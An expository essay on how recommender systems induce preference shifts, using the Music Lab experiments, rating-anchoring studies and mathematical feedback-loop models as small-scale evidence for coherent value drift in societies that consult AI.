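# Recommender-induced preference shifts as small-scale evidence of coherent value drift

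## Induced preference shifts and coherent value drift: the question and its terms

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting how the person will respond. Music services, video sites, online shops and social networks use recommender systems. The software learns from people's choices, and those choices depend partly on what the software has already shown them, so a recommender can change the preferences it is meant to serve. Such a change counts as an induced preference shift if it would not have happened under a stated alternative to the recommender.

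Induced shifts also bear on the larger worry that a society and its AI systems could move together toward a mistaken moral outlook that looks sound from every position inside it. This could happen because people train AI systems on human choices and judgments and then consult those systems. Coherent value drift is the gradual form of this process, in which values change but keep fitting together, so no inconsistency reveals the change. Researchers can't run experiments on this in a whole society, but recommenders offer a smaller case, mostly about tastes and political opinions, in which they can sometimes switch the system on and off or run the same process several times from the same start.

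### The recommender loop

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe a loop in which the system makes recommendations, collects users' responses, and retrains on those responses before recommending again.

The ranking itself can be simple in outline. On the social network X, a neural network takes a user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking the post, replying to it, lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it. X (2026) gives the rule in the documentation of its For You feed:

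score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

X scores each post with a weighted sum of fifteen predictions about what the user will do. Likes and reposts carry positive weights, blocks and reports carry negative ones, and the posts with the highest scores go into the feed. Measured responses such as clicks, likes and viewing time are usually called engagement. The sum does not include a prediction of whether users will later be glad they spent the time.

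Retraining creates a feedback loop, which can go wrong even where nobody's preferences are at stake. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Each day, software sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers report the crime they find there, and the software uses those reports to send officers to the same districts again. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembled the historical one, a change in the record that required no change in the districts themselves.

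A recommender may build up a wrong picture of a person who has stayed the same, or the person may change until the picture is right. It is hard for the operator to tell which has happened. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) uses the term "algorithmic confounding" for what follows when a platform models behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations. This also affects testing, because data that one recommender helped to produce will favour similar recommenders. Ordinary performance figures do not help either. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, provided the user stayed engaged.

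Pedreschi and colleagues complain that the data available to outside researchers typically record what users chose, but not the recommendations that came before or how often the platform retrained. Most studies therefore observe only one part of the feedback loop and have to infer the rest.

### Behaviour, opinion, taste, belief and moral value

Click logs record behaviour, which can change without a change in preferences. Someone who plays more folk music because a service shows them more of it may like it no better than before. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) consider it evident that AI-powered services change what people do, but less evident that they change what people prefer.

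Platforms mostly rely on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want. In this model, changes to a platform can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. Until then, their behaviour looks as if they increasingly like the platform.

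A second kind of evidence is expressed opinion, which comes from asking people directly. People do not always answer honestly, and their answers depend on how a question is worded. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the classic case in which people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and oppose it when they hear the equivalent death rate. Answers and clicks also only partly agree. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender with 698 users, a user's most-clicked category appeared among their stated interests in 77 percent of cases. The average similarity between stated and clicked categories was 0.45, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The audit found that stated interests captured people's main orientation but missed the breadth of what they read from one situation to the next, which it does not treat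 as a failure of the profiles. A change in one measure would still be poor evidence of a change in the other.

A taste is a liking for something, whether or not the person acts on it or reports it. A belief is about how the world is. The difference is clearest in politics. Suppose a viewer's feed fills up with burglaries, she comes to believe burglary is far more common than it is, and she begins to support longer sentences. Her opinion about sentencing has changed, but her view of what justice requires may not have, and in that case accurate crime figures should reverse the change. If they don't, something deeper than a belief may have changed.

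Here, moral values are a person's standards for what anyone ought to do or care about. Kanwal and Tran arrange preferences in four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Values are relatively persistent, and they shape behaviour without fully determining it. A person can act differently on the same values, or adopt new values and act much as before, so behaviour alone is not a reliable measure of whether values have changed. Their review also cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that a society's values change as generations with different early experiences replace one another. An experiment that lasts a few weeks is poorly suited to detecting this kind of change.

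The layers are still connected. Choosing something can itself make a person like it more, and according to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. A click steered by a recommender can therefore develop into a liking. But each step from behaviour toward value needs its own evidence, and because studies use the word "preference" differently, it can be hard to tell how many steps a given study has taken. Franklin and colleagues define it broadly enough to cover any mental process that brings about liking or disliking. Carroll and colleagues use it much more narrowly in their model, for a hidden quantity that accounts for momentary choices, and they acknowledge that this does not lend itself to capturing long-term preferences.

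### A shift compared with what?

Nora, an invented listener, joins a music service that carries two genres, folk and techno. At first she likes them equally. A year later, when she chooses freely from equal numbers of folk and techno tracks, she picks folk 80 times in 100, so her preference has shifted toward folk by 30 percentage points.

How much of that did the recommender induce? Suppose that with random recommendations she would have reached 65 anyway, because her friends play folk. Then the induced shift is 15 points:

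induced shift = preference under the recommender − preference under the alternative = 80 − 65 = 15

Suppose also that a plain list of new releases, newest first, would have taken her to 75. Against that alternative, the same recommender induced a shift of 5 points, and both figures are correct. A claim about an induced shift has no definite meaning unless it specifies the alternative, and much of the public argument about what "the algorithm" does to people leaves it out. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender, as one of their comparisons and call the resulting shifts natural preference shifts.

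Nora lives through her year only once, so nobody can observe the 65 or the 75 for her. Experimenters instead assign many people at random to different feeds and compare averages, which show that a shift occurred in a group but not which members it happened to.

### Coherentism and the alternative coherent systems objection

How well the changed preferences fit together matters because fit is one of the main criteria people use to judge a set of views, and in one family of philosophical theories it is the only criterion.

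Coherentism is a theory of what justifies beliefs, and it begins from a regress. A belief needs a reason, which is usually another belief that needs a reason too. Foundationalists end the chain at basic beliefs that need no support from others. Coherentists deny that support has to run in a line. They hold that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, whose members support one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* compares them to the bricks in an arch.

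Coherence in this sense requires mutual support as well as consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, illustrates mutual support with three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the other two, but each is more probable given the others. Laurence BonJour, whose book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) is the best-known modern defence of coherentism, added further conditions. A system is more coherent if many inferences connect its parts, and less coherent if it splits into unconnected blocks or contains unexplained anomalies.

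The alternative coherent systems objection is that, even if all of this is true, any coherent system has incompatible rivals that fit together just as well. A lawyer could assemble a second file in which Peter was at the scene, owned the gun and came into money. If coherence were enough for justification, the conclusions of both files would be justified, even though at least one is false. So coherence by itself cannot show which system is right. Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, and BonJour himself later abandoned the theory.

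Coherentism is a minority view among theorists of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral philosophy is probably the one area where it is widely accepted, largely through the influence of John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree. The objection applies here too, since two people, or two societies, could each bring their own principles and judgments into agreement and still condemn each other's conclusions.

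Coherentists sometimes compare a coherent set of beliefs to witnesses in court, whose agreement can support a verdict that no single testimony would. The comparison works only if the witnesses have not coached one another. When people train a system on their judgments and its output then shapes their later judgments, the two would likely agree whether or not the judgments are any good. People may cite the system as confirmation of their values, and its builders may cite people's approval as confirmation of the system. Avoiding this circularity would require an external anchor, meaning a standard for judging values that does not itself depend on the process under suspicion.

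Not every gradual change of values is an error. A society that gave up a cruel practice for good reasons would end up with values that fit together, and with institutions and software that reflected them. Drift can also produce coherent values, so telling the two apart depends largely on evidence about how the change came about.

### Five questions for each case

Nora's year can provide a small example of that sort of evidence. Suppose that the first ten tracks on her screen happened to be seven folk and three techno. She played them all, the system retrained on those plays, and the next screen leaned further toward folk. We can ask five questions about her case, and about any real one. A single yes is no cause for alarm, since friends and teachers often cause lasting changes of taste. The worry about values arises only when several of the answers are yes.

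1. Did the system cause the shift? This is the comparison above: 80 against 65, or against 75, with the alternative named. That Nora's taste changed while she was using the service is not enough.

2. Does the shift persist when the cause is removed? Switch Nora to an evenly mixed shelf for six months. If she drifts back to half and half, the recommender was propping up her preference. If she stays near 80, either her taste has changed or something else now does the propping, such as the playlists she saved and the artists she follows. A shift that fades can still matter where nobody ever switches the system off, but at least there is a way back.

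3. Does it confirm itself? In a self-confirming pattern the shifted preference produces choices that support both the preference and the system's predictions. Nora likes folk at 80, the screen is 80 percent folk, she plays folk 80 percent of the time, and retraining changes nothing. Such a resting state is a fixed point. The system's forecasts are now excellent, and their accuracy is no evidence that folk suited her better from the start. Persistence is a separate matter. A taste can outlast the recommender with no loop to sustain it, and a loop can hold a taste in place only for as long as it runs.

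4. Was another, equally endorsed outcome possible? Run the year again with seven techno tracks among the first ten. If Nora ends up as a techno listener, her final taste shows path dependence: it turned on an accident in the first week. To endorse a preference is to want, on reflection, to have it. Franklin and colleagues give the contrary case of people with racist instincts they would rather be rid of. If folk-Nora is content and techno-Nora regrets her year, endorsement gives some reason to prefer the first outcome. If both are equally content, it gives none. Even a one-sided result needs care, because the influence may have produced the approval along with the taste. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, press this point with a woman who ends up satisfied with habits that would have horrified her at the outset.

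5. How deep does the shift go, and how wide? Nora's is a taste. It would go deeper if she came to believe that folk musicians are more skilled, and deeper again if she came to hold that people have a duty to keep acoustic music alive. Width concerns how many people move, and whether they move the same way. If accidents in the first week send half the listeners to folk and half to techno, each of them has a self-confirming taste, but the population still contains both and anyone can compare notes. If one shared model sends everybody to folk, that comparison disappears, and the agreement among listeners starts to look like evidence that folk is simply better.

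## The Music Lab experiments: the same songs, different hits

A small market, unlike Nora's year, can be run several times from the same start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this between October 2004 and March 2005 with a website called Music Lab, as they report in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). The site offered visitors free songs by unknown bands, and the same songs competed for downloads in several separate copies of the market.

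### Eight copies of one market

The menu listed 48 songs from a site where bands post their own music. The researchers left out any band that had toured widely or attracted many visitors to its page. Participants clicked on a song, listened, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it.

The website randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and visitors couldn't see the counts from other worlds. The worlds therefore had the same songs, the same starting point and, on average, the same kind of people.

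The two experiments had 14,341 participants in total. In the first, each visitor saw the songs in a grid, in a different random order. In the second, visitors to the worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. That sorted column is a crude recommender system, since it orders songs by earlier visitors' choices.

Salganik and colleagues defined a song's success as its share of all downloads in its world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share and approaches 1 when a single song takes everything. For unpredictability, they took the difference between a song's shares in two worlds and averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds. With only three worlds, a song that won 6, 2 and 1 percent of downloads would score:

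unpredictability = (|6 − 2| + |6 − 1| + |2 − 1|) / 3 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The market's figure is the average over all 48 songs. Some variation would appear even if everyone ignored the counts, because no two groups of 700 people are identical. To get a baseline for judging the effect of the counts, the researchers made the independent group twice as large as a world, split it in half at random 1,000 times, and measured how far the halves differed.

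The 2006 article gives its main results as charts. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, supply many of the figures:

| | Experiment 1: shuffled grid | Experiment 2: sorted column |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
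| Chance that a visitor to a world tried its top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor to a world tried a mid-ranked song | about 7% | about 5% |

In both experiments, songs' success was more unequal in every world than in the independent group. Success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so the download counts caused part of the variation. Unpredictability rose by about half from the first experiment to the second, but the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

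The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each. The experiments ran one after the other and recruited from different parts of a website for teenagers, so 36 percent of participants were female in the first and 74 percent in the second. The sorted column also combined two influences, since a visitor might try the top song because others had downloaded it or because it was at the top. That distinction may not matter much for a recommender, because recommenders work by ordering the page.

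### Why one history is not enough

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. Salganik and Watts imagine telling a devoted fan that it could just as easily have flopped. The fan can answer that the book succeeded because it was what people wanted, whatever the publishers thought, but the same answer would fit any book that happened to succeed. Settling the matter would require rewinding the world to the day of publication and letting it run again several times. The fan would have a strong case if the book succeeded every time, but if it succeeded only sometimes, chance must have played a part.

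Because history can't be rerun, parallel worlds are the best available test of whether another outcome was possible. Historians can compare societies that developed separately, but those societies differed in many ways from the start. In Music Lab, the worlds initially differed only in which people happened to arrive in each and in what order.

The results also show that agreement within a single world can be misleading. Salganik and colleagues point out that the more people know about one another's choices, the more they seem to agree about music, and the more predictable the hits look in retrospect. But across worlds, the same information made hits harder to predict. Someone who saw only one world's chart would find a clear consensus about the best songs and couldn't tell from the chart that another world had reached a different one. This resembles the alternative coherent systems objection,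 with download counts in place of beliefs.

The outcomes still depended partly on the songs themselves. The experiments measured a song's quality, or more exactly its appeal to this population, by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs by this measure never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Appeal was a poor predictor of success in any one world. In the second experiment, someone who knew each song's share in the independent group would have predicted the shares in a world with only 16 percent less error than someone who assumed that all songs would do equally well.

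When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the first and second experiments had a correlation of 0.93. They suspect that the average over thousands of worlds would closely follow appeal. A single world's ranking therefore partly reflects what people liked beforehand and partly reflects noise from people following one another, and an observer who sees only that world cannot tell how much each contributes.

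The independent group provides a modest outside reference point, since its members came from the same population and chose without seeing the counts. The separation was imperfect because participants could talk to friends who had taken part. Salganik and colleagues discarded data from anyone who reported hearing about a particular song or band from a friend. They note that information leaking between worlds would have made the worlds more alike, so the measured unpredictability is probably too low.

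It is much less clear whether visitors endorsed the different outcomes equally. The researchers did not ask them whether they approved of their world's chart or would have preferred another one. Most visitors had little stake in the chart anyway, since the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none. Each person could take part only once, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether anyone's taste changed for longer than the visit.

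### Turning the chart upside down

The eight worlds diverged by chance. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) caused a divergence deliberately, in a further experiment with 12,207 participants. They first let a ranking build up from real downloads, then inverted it for some of the later visitors. The least downloaded song received the count of the most downloaded, the second least received that of the second most, and so on. From then on, real downloads were added to the false totals.

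For most songs the false popularity became real over time, a self-confirming pattern at the level of the market. But the inverted ranking as a whole did not sustain itself, in part because the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity. Total downloads also fell, probably because the false counts sent people to songs they liked less. If so, the inverted market was worse even by the visitors' own standards, but only someone who could compare its download totals with those of the uninverted market could have seen this.

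Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the recovery. Arnout van de Rijt, a sociologist, argues in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that such markets usually correct themselves. Many people may follow the crowd, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices raise the better option's count, which gives the next group more reason to choose it, so it can rise from a small minority into the lead. He reanalysed earlier experiments in which social influence had at first favoured worse options, and found that the better ones gained ground. He also ran a new, longer experiment, in which the better option eventually dominated in every trial. On this view, some of the distorted rankings in Music Lab may have been temporary.

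The original data are some evidence against that reading. Inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end of both 2006 experiments, and Salganik and colleagues judged that more participants would probably not have changed the results much. But songs can still be changing places while the average is stable, and a few hundred people per world may be too few to reveal a slow recovery.

Self-correction also requires that enough people try the neglected options. Salganik and Watts's 2009 paper describes a smaller replication with 2,930 people, who were older and more international than the first participants. They were assigned to two worlds with sorted columns and one independent group. The worlds were again more unequal and more unpredictable than the independent group, though different songs succeeded. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of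 the second experiment's eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Unpredictability, however, appeared to be lower than before. The researchers suspect this was because visitors to the new worlds listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment, so appealing songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

Every participant saw all 48 songs, however low a song's download count was. Salganik and colleagues chose 48 because it was the most that would fit legibly on a screen, and they expected a longer list to produce more inequality and more unpredictability. A commercial service with millions of songs can show each listener only a tiny fraction of them, so a neglected song has fewer chances to recover.

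### Trying a song and liking it

Music Lab gives much stronger evidence that download counts change which songs people try than that they change how much people like them. In the second experiment, visitors to the worlds were about ten times as likely to try the top song as one in the middle. After listening to a song, they downloaded it 40 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent in the independent group, and their average rating was 3.31 stars, compared with 3.22. Popular songs were also somewhat better on average, which could explain gaps of this size without any change in taste. The download gap was wider in the replication, at 19 percent in the worlds and 14 percent in the independent group. These figures are averages over all songs, so they could hide a higher opinion of the popular songs and a lower opinion of the rest.

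Experiments on displayed ratings bear more directly on what people like. Many recommenders show users a predicted rating for an item, which can act as an anchor and pull their own rating toward it. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) had people re-rate films and altered the predictions some of them saw. People's new ratings moved toward the prediction whether or not it was accurate. They could also detect when a system was manipulating its predictions, but this did not fully protect them from the effect.

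These people were recalling films they might have seen long ago, and vague memories are easier to influence. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, largely avoided this problem by asking participants to rate a television programme immediately after watching it. The ratings still followed the displayed prediction, and the effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was.

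In a later experiment, *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius et al., 2019) compared people's ratings after they saw the system's real predictions raised, lowered or left accurate. When the display combined stars with a number, ratings were 0.60 stars higher after raised predictions than after lowered ones. Compared with accurate predictions, raised ones increased ratings by about 0.20 stars and lowered ones reduced them by about 0.39.

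Part of this effect probably comes from how people use the scale. Someone who has just seen "4.3" may choose a higher number without having enjoyed the programme any more. Ratings given after raised and lowered predictions differed by 0.80 stars when the display was a precise number, and by 0.45 when it could take only two values. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* identifies the match between the display and the rating scale as one cause of the bias but not the only one, and none of the seven displays removed it. It is still uncertain whether the rest of the effect is a change in liking, and people gave these ratings within minutes of seeing the prediction.

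Even so, a recommender that retrains on such ratings is learning partly from its own display. Suppose it shows 4.0 for the programme that deserves 3.0, and people move a fifth of the way toward whatever they see. They rate it 3.2, so the prediction looks more accurate than it was. If the system then adopts their average as its new prediction, the process continues:

next prediction = 3.0 + 0.2 × (current prediction − 3.0)

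The prediction goes from 4.0 to 3.2, then 3.04, then 3.008. The only fixed point is 3.0, so in this simple case a weak pull on ratings contaminates the data for a while but does not produce a lasting error.

The arithmetic depends on people's underlying liking staying the same and on people continuing to rate the programme. If exposure changes taste, liking doesn't stay the same, and mathematical models of that case can have several endpoints. People may also stop rating the programme when the system uses its prediction to choose what they see. If the system had started at 1.0 instead of 4.0, it might have stopped recommending the programme, so few people would have supplied the ratings needed to correct the prediction.

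Music Lab's chart was not personalized, so it could make a song similarly hard to notice for everyone in a world at once. A shared signal like this can also anchor people's judgments. *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, examines the bias introduced by average user ratings as well as by personalized predictions.

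## Two mathematical models of a recommender and a user who change each other

In the rating example, the recommender's error died out because people's liking for the programme stayed at 3.0 while the prediction changed. In two mathematical models, people's liking can change too. A person's response to a recommendation changes what they like, which affects their next response.

The simplest version comes from Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. It has the same form as the rating example:

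next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

In the rating example 1 + k was 0.2, so each round removed four-fifths of the remaining error. If k is greater than zero, each round widens the gap instead. The fixed point is still at −b/k, but a person who starts even slightly to one side of it moves further away each round.

### Interest that grows with every click

Jiang and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted to separate the user's part in the feedback loop from the system's. They write μₜ(a) for a user's interest in item a at time t, which is positive for items the user likes and negative for items the user dislikes. Interests are weakly degenerate if they stray arbitrarily far from where they began, even if they come back in between. They are strongly degenerate if they go arbitrarily far and stay away. In symbols, with probability 1:

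weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

Here ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ is the distance between current and initial interests, taken over all items. Letting this distance grow to infinity is partly a convenience, since the results carry over to a bounded scale, where a degenerate interest approaches one end.

The paper's two theorems concern a single item that the system shows again and again. Theorem 1 supposes that there is some level μ° with the following properties:

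P(interest rises) > 0 whenever μₜ ≥ μ°

P(interest falls) > 0 whenever μₜ ≤ μ°

So a user at or above the level always has some chance of becoming more interested, and a user at or below it always has some chance of becoming less interested. If a technical continuity condition also holds, interest is weakly degenerate.

Theorem 2 adds two conditions. No single step may exceed some constant c, and far from the middle, interest must move outward on average by more than some fixed amount ε > 0:

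|μₜ₊₁ − μₜ| ≤ c

average change > ε when μₜ is high enough, and < −ε when μₜ is low enough

Interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ and does not return, which is strong degeneracy.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated user who decides separately whether to click on each item shown. The probability of a click depends on current interest, and the click or non-click then changes that interest by a small amount δ:

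P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

new interest = μ + δ after a click, μ − δ after a non-click

If an item has δ = 0.01, a user whose interest is 0.5 clicks 62 percent of the time, so interest rises by about 0.0024 per showing on average. At an interest of 2, the user clicks 88 percent of the time and the average rise is three times as large. At −0.5, interest falls by the same average amount as it rises at 0.5. A user who starts at zero is equally likely to click or not, so the first few responses can determine whether the user comes to love or hate the item.

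The simulation drew each item's δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click lowers interest in about half the items. The paper applies Theorem 2 to every item, but it can't hold for those with a negative δ, because interest in them keeps returning to zero. They do satisfy Theorem 1, because there is always some chance of one more rise, so interest would eventually reach any level, though only after an astronomically long wait. Weak degeneracy alone is therefore not much of a warning, and the practical worry is strong degeneracy.

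### Why better predictions speed up the drift

At every step the simulated system served five items from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing them, listed here from the fastest drift to the slowest:

1. Optimal Oracle serves the five items with the largest δ, whose clicks raise interest most.
2. Oracle has exact access to the user's current interests and serves the five highest.
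3. Thompson sampling estimates click rates from experience. For each item it draws a plausible rate at random, with a wider spread for items it has tried less, and serves the highest draws.
4. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to the observed click rate of rarely tried items and serves every untried item before repeating any.
5. Random picks five items without regard to the user.

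Under every method except Random, both the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

Accurate prediction speeds the drift because the system recommends items the user will probably click. Those clicks raise the user's interest in the same items, so they stay at the top of the list at the next step. A less accurate system spreads its recommendations over more items, so each one gets less reinforcement. But adding a little noise to the Oracle made the drift faster, because it occasionally led the system to recommend an item with a larger δ than the initial favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

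Random recommendation serves each item in about one step out of twenty. For an item with positive δ, the changes in interest still add up in the same direction, so interest reaches the same extremes, only later. People's tastes can therefore keep drifting apart even when they see some variety. Jiang and colleagues think this could explain the apparently odd finding that getting news through online services is associated with both more political polarization and more exposure to the other side.

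To stop the drift, a system has to stop showing the same items. If it shows five items per step and never shows any item more than 20 times, it needs at least one new item every four steps. A fixed pool would soon run out, but one that grows in proportion to time can keep up. In simulations of 10,000 steps, a pool growing at that rate stopped degeneration under Thompson sampling, UCB and Random, and slower growth was enough for UCB and Random. Even the faster growth did not stop degeneration under either Oracle, because both kept returning to items already at the top instead of showing new ones.

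### Taste as a direction

In Jiang and colleagues' model, a user's interest in an item can grow without limit, and every item is independent of the rest. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) instead represents a user's preferences as an arrow p and each item as an arrow q, both of length 1, so preferences can change direction but not grow overall. The arrows' dimensions could stand for musical genres or political themes. The user's affinity for an item is the inner product p·q, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposed.

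Each recommendation moves the preferences according to this rule:

pₜ₊₁ is proportional to pₜ + η (pₜ·qₜ) qₜ

The model then rescales the new arrow to length 1. The step size η determines how impressionable the user is. The update moves p toward an item the user likes and away from one the user dislikes. This is a form of biased assimilation, the tendency to accept material that fits one's existing views and resist material that doesn't. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, trace the idea to experiments in which people became more extreme after seeing identical, inconclusive evidence. Those experiments concerned opinions, so extending the rule to musical taste is an assumption.

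Proposition 1 covers a system that recommends the same item every time. The user's preferences converge to q if the initial affinity is positive, and to −q if it is negative. Writing aₜ for the affinity after t recommendations, and keeping the step size constant:

1/aₜ² = 1 + (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a₀² − 1)

The printed proposition has −t in the exponent, but its proof gives −2t, and working through one step by hand confirms the proof.

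Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the starting affinity is 0.10, so the user is only slightly better than indifferent. The last bracket is then 99:

after 25 recommendations: 1/a² = 1 + 0.0085 × 99 ≈ 1.84, so a ≈ 0.74

after 50 recommendations: 1/a² = 1 + 0.000073 × 99 ≈ 1.007, so a ≈ 0.996

Now suppose this user is a listener who mainly likes choral music and has an affinity of 0.10 for both tango and bluegrass. The three genres are at right angles to one another. If the system recommends only tango, her affinities change as follows:

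| Recommendations so far | Tango | Bluegrass | Choral music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.996 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

If the system recommends only bluegrass, the tango and bluegrass columns swap and nothing else changes. Either way, the listener is almost perfectly satisfied after 50 recommendations, but her taste is different in each case and hardly any of her original taste remains. Both endpoints are fixed points, and the system's predictions are nearly perfect at both. We can't tell which outcome is better from her satisfaction with what she now hears, for the same reason that we can't choose between two coherent sets of beliefs by coherence alone. The model also has no separate measure of endorsement.

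The system has no reason to prefer one outcome either. Dean and Morgenstern measure its performance by regret, the total shortfall from perfect affinity:

regret = Σ (1 − affinity)

In this example, regret comes to about 18 however long the service runs, equivalent to the listener hearing 18 tracks that left her indifferent and loving all the rest. The total is the same for tango and bluegrass. Recommending choral music from the start would have produced a regret of only about 0.06, so a system that had data on her initial taste and optimized only for her next response would have recommended that. But averaged over a million recommendations, a regret of 18 is negligible. Dean and Morgenstern prove that regret stays bounded for any item the user likes at all, and conclude that maximizing affinity is almost trivially easy in their model. The system doesn't need to learn much about the user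 if it can wait for her preferences to change.

The recommender does need to detect whether the user's initial reaction is positive. If her affinity for tango had started at −0.10, the same 50 recommendations would have made her detest it.

### The same content can split a population

Dean and Morgenstern took their update rule from *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019), a paper about messages that reach everyone, such as advertisements and political campaigns. In it, Hązła, Jin and colleagues proved that if opinions start spread evenly in all directions and everyone receives the same sequence of completely random messages, the population splits into two equal groups with opposite views.

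This happens because each message stretches the population's opinions along one line. People who agree with the message move toward it, and people who disagree move toward its opposite. If the opinions start out spread like a ball, repeated stretching, even in random directions, makes the ball longer and thinner until almost everyone is near one end or the other. The long axis keeps moving as new messages arrive, so what the two groups disagree about depends on which messages happened to arrive and when. Random content isn't neutral in this model, which is a reason for caution about using random recommendations as a baseline, as Carroll and colleagues do.

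Under this rule, a message and its exact opposite have identical effects, so nobody can ever persuade an opponent by direct argument. This contributes to the split. Hązła and colleagues acknowledge that some research has found that exposure to conflicting views reduces polarization in certain settings. Their model also leaves out conversation between individuals.

*Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hazła, 2025) adds conversation between people. At each step, one randomly chosen person influences another by the same kind of rule. Unless the initial opinions divide into groups at right angles to each other, everyone ends up, with probability 1, at one of two opposite points. The paper's definition of polarization includes the case where everyone ends up at the same point, which happens if their opinions start close enough together. The proof doesn't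 establish how long this takes, and it doesn't cover people who can influence only their contacts in a social network.

If personalized recommendation gives every user the available item closest to their taste, users gather around the items in the catalogue rather than at two poles. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. With a catalogue of 50 items, ten thousand listeners with slightly different tastes would end up in 50 groups, and the differences within each group would disappear.

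### Recommendations that leave preferences in place

Dean and Morgenstern propose that the recommender instead aim to keep a user's preferences close to where they started. Regret is then the total shortfall from perfect agreement between current and initial preferences. Always recommending the closest available item fails by this standard unless that item matches the user's initial preferences exactly. Otherwise, her preferences shift to match the item and stay there, so regret grows in proportion to the number of recommendations.

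Their remedy is to draw items at random from a carefully chosen mix. Suppose a listener's taste is halfway between two items, 30 degrees from each, so her affinity for both is 0.87. If the system chooses between them by tossing a coin, the pulls roughly cancel and her taste stays near the middle.

This works only if the items are close enough. If they are 60 degrees from her taste on either side, a short run of the first item can move her so far toward it that she starts to dislike the second. From then on, both items push her the same way. The system still shows each item with equal probability, but she ends up liking one and disliking the other, and which one she likes depends on chance. In this symmetrical case, the limit is 45 degrees on either side of her taste.

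In general, a mix stretches preferences most along one particular direction, and that is where they tend to settle. Mathematically it is the dominant eigenvector of the matrix

Σ αᵢ qᵢ qᵢᵀ

where αᵢ is the probability of recommending item i. The system has to choose the probabilities so that this direction matches the user's initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that a computer can check efficiently whether such probabilities exist.

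Their guarantee has several conditions. The catalogue must have items surrounding the user's initial taste, without relying too heavily on items far from it. The items in the mix must not conflict with one another or with that taste. The user must also become less impressionable over time, with a step size that shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the proof requires it to start small. With a constant step size, each new item would keep shifting the preferences, so they would never fully settle.

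Under these conditions, and for given settings of the step size, regret will with high probability grow with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. This is very slow, since the logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand. If the mix can only approximate the initial preferences, the guarantee weakens by an amount that grows with every recommendation.

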